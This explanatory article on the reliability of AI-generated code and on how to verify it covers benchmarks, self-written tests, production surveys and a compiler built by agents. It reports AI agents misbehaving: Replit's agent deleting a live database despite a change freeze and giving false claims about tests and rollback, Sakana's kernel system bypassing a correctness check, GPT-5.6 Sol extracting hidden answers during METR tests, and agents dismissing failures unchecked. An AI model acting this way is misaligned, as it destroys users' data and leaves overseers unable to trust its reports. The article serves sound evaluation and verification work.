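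With the plain prompt, the team counted 2,508 numeric overflows in Rust, 44% of all the errors that occurred while Rust programs ran. It counted 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. The models are unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic in Rust. When a result is too large for its variable, a Rust program compiled in debug mode stops and reports the overflow. This Java code carries on:

```java
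int width = 100000;
int height = 100000;
int area = width * height;   // 1410065408
```

The right answer is 10 billion, but a Java `int` holds at most about 2.1 billion, so the program continues with a number wrong by a factor of seven. C and C++ usually do the same. A tester who sees no error message may conclude that the program works. Input errors show a similar pattern, with 1,264 in Rust and 1,045 in Java but only 69 in C++ and 36 in C. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines and can fill variables with the wrong values.

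Nogueira and colleagues included only programs that had already failed, so the figure of 86,726 is not a failure rate. Their study shows which errors are common, not how often models make them. They also left out programs that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer, because a compiler or an error message can't identify those. These silent failures are often the worst kind in safety-relevant code.

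The number of compilation errors again depended on the model. On the same C++ problems, the weakest model, Qwen2.5 14B, made 2,486 compilation errors, while the newest model tested, GPT-oss:120b, made 102. The researchers conclude that all models often make basic mistakes, such as forgetting to load a library, but only one of GPT-oss:120b's C++ compilation errors was a missing library.

The models also got the error message and a chance to repair their programs. When the problem was a missing library, the error went away in 80% of cases, but the new program passed all its tests in only 12%. Runtime errors were harder to repair, and fewer than one in ten ended in a program that passed. Newer models are likely to do much better.

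Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most commercial software. *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic* (Staron, 2026) reviews a study in which three models tried to reproduce 212 real changes to eight open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The researchers compiled each change, ran static analysis on it and ran the project's own tests. Success ranged from 0% on some projects to 60% on others. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the differences between projects are more informative than the success rates themselves. A team that gets good results from an assistant in one codebase can't assume it will do as well in another.

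### Passing tests and being accepted

Even code that passes a project's own tests may not be good enough for the people who run the project. METR published a study of this in March 2026, using patches (proposed changes to existing code) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An automated grader accepts a patch if it passes the tests that came with the real fix.

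METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems and either accepted each one or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. All but 31 of the patches had passed the automated grader.

Reviewers can be strict, inconsistent or simply in a bad mood, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the best score that anyone could expect and divides the models' results by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

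34 / 68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Patches rejected for poor quality include some that solve the problem but are long-winded or ignore the project's style. Those patches don't hurt anyone, so the result doesn't mean that half of the code that passes its tests is wrong. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude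 Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

The share of patches that were broken must therefore be lower than the share the maintainers rejected, unless the maintainers missed many faults. They may have missed some, because METR had uploaded old versions of the projects and they could not run the usual automated checks. They had to find faults by reading the code, which is a weak method even for experts.

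In other ways the set-up put the models at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch and resubmit it. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks were small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models are included. When METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year and is not statistically significant.

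### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. Suppose the task is to write a function that refuses negative quantities, and the hidden test requires the error message "Quantity must be positive". A model that writes "Quantity cannot be negative" fails the test even though its function does what the task asked.

METR checked whether the grader was rejecting valid patches by showing its maintainers 31 patches that had failed. These covered 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve, where such errors are most likely. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing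 on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is consistent with METR's result. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these by running the tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

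Some of the broken tasks had tests that demanded details the task never mentioned, and some had incomplete or misleading descriptions. These faults make models look worse than they are. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named inadequate test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Experts given the same information about a task can evidently disagree about whether its tests are good enough.

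The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because the test is weak, because it guesses a detail missing from the task description, or because it reproduces the original fix from its training data. It can also satisfy a test without doing the task, which researchers call test gaming. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

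OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits when people blame a low score on the test. But it also reported weak tests that inflate its models' scores, and the engineers it hired found more broken tasks than its own agents did. It also has a practical reason to want accurate benchmarks, because it uses coding evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release. A benchmark that underrates a model's abilities could make a dangerous model look harmless.

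### Failures after release

Figures on how often generated code fails once real customers depend on it come mostly from surveys, since controlled studies can't measure this. Companies that sell a remedy ran most of those surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on one by Undo, which makes debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software. In the previous six months, 81% had seen a production incident or outage that they linked to AI coding tools. The leaders surveyed estimated that 35% of their AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

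The 81% sounds alarming, but it counts companies and not changes. Suppose one generated change in 1,000 causes an outage, and a company releases 2,000 such changes in six months. The chance of at least one outage is then

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

A company with a very low failure rate would therefore probably still answer yes. The answer also depends on how much of the code AI writes. If AI writes half of a company's code and is as reliable as the staff, about half of the outages caused by faulty code will involve AI. The survey shows that failures of generated code reach production at many companies that can't easily tolerate them, but it can't show that generated code is worse than human code without the number of changes and the number of outages from human code over the same period.

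Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running systems. Technology leaders rated AI code above their own staff's code at review for its clean structure and consistent style. Once it was running, however, AI code had close to twice as many critical problems as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". This fits the idea that tidy code gets an easy review, but the article does not explain how New Relic counted the problems.

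The human code in the comparison had been through peer review, while most of the teams said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line. If a company reviewed only its human code, its AI code could cause twice as many problems even if both had started out equally good. The remedy would then be to review the AI code, and switching back to human programmers without reviewing their work would not help.

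Tangermann's *AI Code Is a Bug-Filled Mess* covers a report by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, which found generated code far more error-prone than human code. Such a comparison is more useful than a count of companies with outages, but programmers choose which work to give to an assistant, and that can bias the result. AI code will look better than it is if they hand over the dull, simple changes, and worse if they hand over whatever they don't understand. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to people and assistants, review all the changes the same way, and count the failures per change for months after release.

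## Can an assistant be trusted to test its own work and report the result?

An agent that changes code usually writes tests for the change, runs them and tells the user that they pass. This message can mislead in three ways. The tests may contain the same mistake as the code, the agent may report a result that never occurred, or the code may score well without doing the task. Each problem needs its own remedy. Better tests don't prevent an invented result, and an accurate report is of little use if the tests are wrong.

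### Tests that repeat the mistake

The assistant's test for the pump function passed because it used the same faulty formula as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write short Python programs, kept only faulty ones, and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation where the model was given only the task description.

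Tests the models wrote from both the code and the task description caught only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, so the models seem to take their expected answers from the code whenever they can see it. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) had already found this tendency in an older model, which rejected a correct expected answer because the faulty code returned something else.

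Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, does not reveal this. Konstantinou and colleagues found that it averaged at least 95% for every model, whether the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code or from the task description alone. The pump test also runs every line of the function. It includes an input for which the function gives a wrong answer, but that wrong answer is written into the test as the expected result.

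*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately on 6,066 faulty programs. For about a third of the programs, the generated tests included an input that produced a wrong answer. For only 1% to 2% did the tests also have the correct expected answer, and so expose the fault. The researchers then hid the code and had the models work out the expected answers from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case.

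Both studies set out to use difficult faults. Hamidi and colleagues, for example, discarded any fault that a quarter or more of the available tests exposed. They also used small or older models such as GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3. The detection rates would therefore be higher for faults in general, and probably for better models. The drop in performance when a model is shown the code is the more useful result, because it appeared in all five models.

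#### Tests that protect a fault

A test that expects the wrong answer can also hinder a later repair. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 changes merged into three large Python projects, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests, which are meant to warn programmers when a later change breaks something that used to work.

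Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one case from the scientific library SciPy, the planted fault made a function stop with an error when called with its default settings. The generated test required that error, so it would pass until somebody repaired the function and then fail, making the repair look like the mistake.

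Many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Such a tool would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault and kept the ones that passed only with the fault in place. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that depended on the fault through as many as 49 later changes, and 83% to 91% still passed only when it was present.

#### Stronger models and second opinions

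Agents built on stronger models also struggle to write good tests, even from a specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), the best of six agents wrote test suites that caught 55% of planted faults, and four caught less than 40%. The same agents wrote software that passed up to 93% of the reference tests, but their test suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

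Generated tests also reject correct code. On average, 88% of the individual tests in *TestSuiteBench* were valid, but a single wrong test makes a suite fail a correct program. If each test has an 88% chance of being valid and the errors are independent, a suite of five is entirely valid only 0.88⁵ ≈ 53% of the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports similar rates for whole suites. The suites that four models wrote from specifications accepted the correct human program only 30% to 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted it most often but failed only 13% of the wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of the wrong programs, but also more than half of the correct ones. The figures for wrong programs are rough because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

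*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well an agent's own passing tests indicate that its code works. In the study, ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, and the agents never saw the results. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was 68.6% when its last test run had passed and 68.1% when that run had failed.

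The results were worst when the previous stage contained a fault. The agents' own tests often still passed on the next stage, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. The researchers also examined 60 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests addressed every requirement and passed. In 46 of them, the agent had the information it needed, because the specifications stated or implied the behaviour it got wrong.

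Software can fail a hidden test and still behave correctly. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, mostly because the agent had used names or data types that didn't match the tests. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and a Tencent model came third in the comparison. Neither point would explain why the agents' own tests predicted the outcome so poorly.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second agent do the testing helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding from its code, notes or tests. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 versions of the same program in several languages. Versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared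 failures came from weak points in the specification, which every agent had read. A majority vote among the versions still reduced failures considerably, so a second opinion is worth having, but agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently.

Some generated tests don't run the risky part of the program. Programmers often replace a real component with a stand-in, called a mock, so that a test runs quickly and needs no equipment. A mock of the pump's motor controller might accept any number and report success, so a test that uses it can't show that the real controller expects different units. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely to add mocks in real projects. Tests with mocks are easy to generate, but they may show less about how the real parts work together.

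### Reports of things that did not happen

A model generates its report the same way it generates its code, by producing likely text. Programming tasks very often end with "All tests pass", and a model can write that whether or not the tests ran.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts, which Fortune reported, the agent deleted his business's live database after he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that rolling back to an earlier version of the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and other data, and headlines listed in the entry mention 4,000 invented users.

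Most of this comes from Lemkin's account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called it unacceptable. His statement, as Fortune quotes it, doesn't mention the invented users, the test results or the false claim about the rollback. The agent's own explanation, that it panicked and ignored instructions, is not good evidence of what happened, though many headlines repeated it, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

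The false claim about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have stopped trying to recover the data. It's unclear whether the agent made the claim up or did not know that a rollback was available. Either way, trying the rollback would have shown whether the claim was true. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

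Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The separation is probably the most important change, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction like Lemkin's freeze. None of these changes would prevent an agent from inventing a test result.

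An assistant's report can also be true but misleading. *SCATE* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini-CLI agent wrote tests for a program that reads command-line options, announced that they were "generated and verified", and stopped. The tests may well have passed, but they covered only 31% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take).

Agents also often dismiss test failures without checking the cause. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. An agent can easily check such a claim by running the same test on the code as it was before the change, but the agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been right, since 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

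### Good scores without the work

Test gaming means passing a test without doing the task. The danger is greatest when a system generates many attempts and keeps the ones with the best scores, as one from the Japanese company Sakana AI did in February 2025.

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and do most of the calculations in modern AI. It took operations from PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and for each one it generated many kernels and built on the fastest. Sakana said these kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

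The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. *CudaForge* (2025), which describes a later system for the same job, says a kernel is correct if its output matches PyTorch's on every test case, and its performance is its speed compared with PyTorch's. Sakana had already discarded some kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. Outsiders then tried to verify the remaining speedups and failed. The company admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologised and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that early results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article. A gain of 100% means twice as fast, far below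 the 10 to 100 times in the announcement.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 happens to avoid the check and appears to run 100 times as fast as PyTorch, while the best correct kernel runs twice as fast. A person who tries five kernels will probably never see a faulty one, but a system that generates 5,000 will produce about five, rank them at the top and use them as examples for the next round.

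For their revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team also built a stricter benchmark, which checks each kernel with several kinds of input and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. Kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark, so the system did produce real improvements.

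The gamed kernels remain in the collection Sakana published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used this collection for comparison, but had to reject kernels that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch and use the fastest genuine one instead.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the lab also corrected the benchmark. Dozens of tasks had taken only microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide differences in speed. The lab made these tasks larger, which raised one task's running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. METR had also flagged 43 tasks, some of which had outputs close to zero or nearly the same for every input, so code that ignored its input could still pass. The lab repaired the tasks it could, replaced the rest, and added a way to test with more varied random numbers.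 It still recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, because new ways of gaming the benchmark kept appearing after it had blocked the known ones.

#### Checking a claim against the hardware

Physical limits can expose some false results without anyone having to understand the code. Suppose an agent reports that its kernel adds two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 4-byte numbers, in 5 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. The chip has to read both matrices from memory and write a third, so it moves

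3 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 201 MB.

The H100's main memory can transfer at most about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes at least

201 MB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 60 microseconds.

A time of 5 microseconds would require memory 12 times as fast as the chip's main memory. The chip also has a faster memory that can keep data from an earlier run, but it holds only about 50 MB, too little to account for the difference. Either the kernel didn't do all the work or the clock didn't measure all of it.

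For other operations, the limit is the speed of calculation. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of the same size, with 2-byte numbers. Moving the data takes at least 29 microseconds, but the roughly 137 billion arithmetic operations take at least 138 microseconds, so any reported time below that must be wrong.

This check can rule out a reported result but can't confirm one. A time of 90 microseconds for the addition is physically possible, but the kernel may still have skipped half the work on a slow run or returned the wrong numbers. The check also needs an accurate measurement of how much data the kernel read and wrote.

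#### A measurement that test gaming spoiled

No physical limit applies to most measures of what an AI system can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more gaming than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

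| Treatment of gamed attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and the lowest is less than a day and a half of work.

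All three methods have drawbacks. Counting the attempts as failures underrates the model if it could have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model games a test. Any gaming that METR failed to detect counts as a success in all three estimates.

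METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It relied partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

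### What agents gain from running code

Despite these problems, an agent that runs its code has an advantage over a model that only writes it. An error message from a compiler or a chip contains information that did not come from the model, and the model can use that information to correct its code.

Lange and colleagues compared two ways of using the same amount of computation to translate PyTorch operations into kernels. Models either made many separate attempts or received a summary of the errors after each failed attempt and tried again. The feedback produced more working kernels, and the full system translated 95% of the 200 tasks. The team also had language models screen kernels before running them on real chips. In small test sets, these models judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error. Screening increased the share of kernels that then passed on the hardware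 by up to 30%. A check by another model can therefore save time, as long as kernels are accepted only after they pass on the real chip.

Agents can also repair their earlier work when they notice a fault in it. In *FeatureArc*, they noticed a fault from a previous stage only 50 times, about 5% of the opportunities, but repaired it in 34 of them.

Feedback helps less when it comes from tests that the agent wrote itself. *TDD-Agent* (2026) presents an agent that repeatedly runs its tests and revises both its code and its tests in response. Most of the agent's remaining failures were programs that passed its own tests but failed the project's. If the agent misunderstands the task, it can revise the code and tests until they agree but are both wrong.

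### How to make a result trustworthy

A user can remove most of the need to trust an agent's report by changing who runs the tests and where. The test program's raw output is better evidence than a summary, as long as it goes straight to the user or to a log the agent can't change. The output should show the exact command, the version of the code, and how many tests ran, failed or were skipped. An agent could truthfully report no failures after a run that found no tests, and these counts would let the user see that none ran.

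The agent should also not be able to edit the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable. Otherwise it can make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. It may still write its own tests, and when a new requirement means an old test has to change, a person can review that change separately from the change to the code. *FeatureArc* went further by keeping its hidden tests and scoring outside the agent's workspace, which also made it harder to write code that works only on the tests.

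Finally, someone else should rerun the tests on a clean machine, using only the submitted code. This exposes invented results, as well as real ones that depended on a leftover file or a setting on the agent's machine. For most software, the rerun takes minutes and can be automated. For a claim about speed, the second person should use their own timing code, since a flaw in the original would produce the same false result again.

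Rerunning a test won't correct a wrong expected answer. The pump test, for example, would pass on any machine until somebody replaced its expected answer with the one from the pharmacists' table.

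## What can generated code be checked against?

The pharmacists' dosing table revealed the missing 60 because its numbers did not come from the code. Making such a table is a lot of work, but a team can often get correct answers from other sources outside the model.

An older program that already does the job is usually the most useful check, because it gives an answer for any input. If a hospital is replacing a pump whose software has worked for ten years, it can run the same million orders through the old and new programs and compare the results. An established test suite covers only a fixed set of cases, but people have often spent years correcting it and adding cases that once caused problems.

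Recorded data shows what people really enter. The hospital could run last year's 10,000 orders through the code and compare each calculated rate with the one a pharmacist approved. Such records contain oddities a tester probably wouldn't invent, like the birth dates in 1900. They also contain old mistakes and leave out most rare cases. If one order in 100,000 is for a very premature baby, there is only about a 10% chance that 10,000 orders will include one.

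Physical measurement is slow but doesn't depend on anyone's software. A technician could enter the order for the 80 kg patient, put a measuring cylinder under the pump's outlet and wait 20 minutes. The cylinder should then hold 5 mL. If the code left out the factor of 60, it would hold about 0.08 mL, less than two drops.

A tester can check generated code against properties that must hold for every input. For example, a compressed file must decompress to the original, and a transfer between two bank accounts must not change their combined balance. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any particular input, but many wrong answers also satisfy these properties.

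### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing gives two implementations the same inputs and investigates every difference in output. Suppose a hospital moves the software for its admission records from Python to C, and an assistant translates the function that finds the day of the week. The software stores each date as the number of days since 1 January 1970, which was a Thursday, and numbers the weekdays from 0 for Sunday. Both versions calculate

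```
(days + 4) % 7
```

where `%` gives the remainder after a division. The translation looks perfect, and it agrees with the original on every date from 1970 onwards. But the archive goes back to 1955, so a tester runs both versions on 10,000 random dates since then and gets many differences, all before 1970. For 22 December 1969, which is day −10, Python correctly returns 1 for Monday, while C returns −6. The two languages define the remainder of a negative number differently.

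The reference that code is checked against can also be wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

Sometimes two compilers give different results and neither is wrong. The blogger shbhmrzd (2026) compared GCC, a C compiler that thousands of people have worked on since 1987, with a new one written by AI. In one test program, a function called itself until the calls were 10 million levels deep. The program crashed when compiled with the new compiler, and also with GCC unless GCC's optimiser was on. The C language doesn't guarantee that a program can nest calls this deeply, so the difference is not a bug.

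### A C compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write the new compiler from scratch in early 2026. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. Each agent picked an unfinished task, worked on it and then started another, without supervision.

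At first, every agent could work on a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of its tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to compile it. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because the kernel is a single program built from thousands of files. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

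Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then combined them into one kernel. If that kernel worked, the fault was not in the files from the new compiler. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down where the fault was. If one file among 256 is faulty, halving the set of possible files each time finds it in eight rounds. The method let different agents fix different bugs in different files.

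Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. For example, two files might each use a little more memory than GCC's versions and run out only when one calls the other. A kernel with 2,844 C files has about 4 million pairs, too many to try one by one. Carlini found the faulty pairs with delta debugging, a method that keeps removing parts of a failing case as long as it still fails.

GCC supplied trusted parts of the kernel, so any failure had to come from the files that the new compiler had built. The final check was still whether the whole kernel worked, so a file could pass despite a fault in a function that never ran during the check.

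#### Why the tests had to be nearly perfect

Carlini writes that the program that judges the agents' work must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". A person working alongside an assistant may notice that a program does something odd even though it passes the tests, and say so, but agents that work alone for two weeks get no such correction. If the tests accept a compiler that mishandles negative numbers, the agents move on to the next task, and later work builds on the fault.

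The agents wrote the code without help, but they relied on Carlini to decide what counted as correct. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He looked for good test suites, watched for the agents' typical mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop changes that broke existing code. In InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, one commenter points out that a human engineer had to "constantly redesign tests".

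#### What the compiler could not do

According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But on ordinary PC processors, the first stage of starting Linux needs 16-bit code. The compiler's code for that stage was over 60 KB, and Linux allows 32 KB, so it calls GCC instead. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into machine code and join the pieces into one program, were still buggy, so the published demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed.

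Outside users soon found more problems. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), harshanu reports that the example program in the project's instructions did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler looked for standard files in the wrong places. The agents' tests did not reveal this, probably because their machines were set up differently.

harshanu also tried to build the Linux kernel. The new compiler accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. harshanu traced them to incorrect entries that the new compiler had written for the linker. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini's result. His demonstration used GCC's assembler, and the incorrect entries may have come from the new one.

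SQLite compiled and answered every query in harshanu's benchmark correctly, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds the GCC build took. One query accounted for nearly all of this time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without that query, the new build would be roughly 12 times slower than the GCC build.

harshanu explains the slow query by saying that each step takes about four times as long, which adds up over roughly a billion steps. This can't be right. If every step takes four times as long, the total also takes four times as long, however many steps there are. GCC's version also can't have done a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, because that would be more than 20 billion steps a second. The two versions probably took different routes through SQLite's code. If so, the new compiler may have mistranslated something, and a comparison of the answers alone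 would not show it.

*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, describes other faults that tests with valid programs would miss. Its author, who has written several commercial compilers, reports that the generated compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that define the same name twice. He suspects this is because the model was trained mostly on code that compiles. The compiler also contains code for an optimisation that it never performs. The programs it produces still give the right answers without that optimisation, so testing their output wouldn't reveal that it is missing.

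Chris Lattner, who created Clang, read the source code of the compiler the agents wrote. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it real progress and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had aimed to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite.

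### Fuzzing

Fuzzing gives a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for failures. Suppose a program receives messages in which the first byte gives the length of the text that follows. A normal message is a 5 followed by HELLO. A fuzzer changes the 5 to 200 without changing the text. A C program that doesn't check the length then reads 195 bytes past the end of the message, and might send back part of somebody's password. A sanitizer would stop the program and report the error.

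Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program, because the program rejects most of them immediately. Coverage-guided fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input runs. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

Crashes are easy to recognise, but finding wrong answers requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, describes two solutions. YARPGen generates random C programs and computes what each should print. Csmith generates programs without an expected output, so testers compile each one with two compilers, run both versions and compare what they print.

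Someone tested the new compiler with both tools and found that it silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Carlini had reported a 99% pass rate on most established test suites, including GCC's. The compiler's errors were mostly in details that ordinary programs rarely depend on. In C, for example, `-8u` has a type that can't hold negative values, so with 32-bit numbers it equals 4,294,967,288, but the new compiler could treat it as −8.

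Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly. Each time it found a program that the compiler got wrong, another tool shrank that program to a few lines. He gave the short version to OpenAI's Codex, along with GCC and LLVM as references, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith produced no errors.

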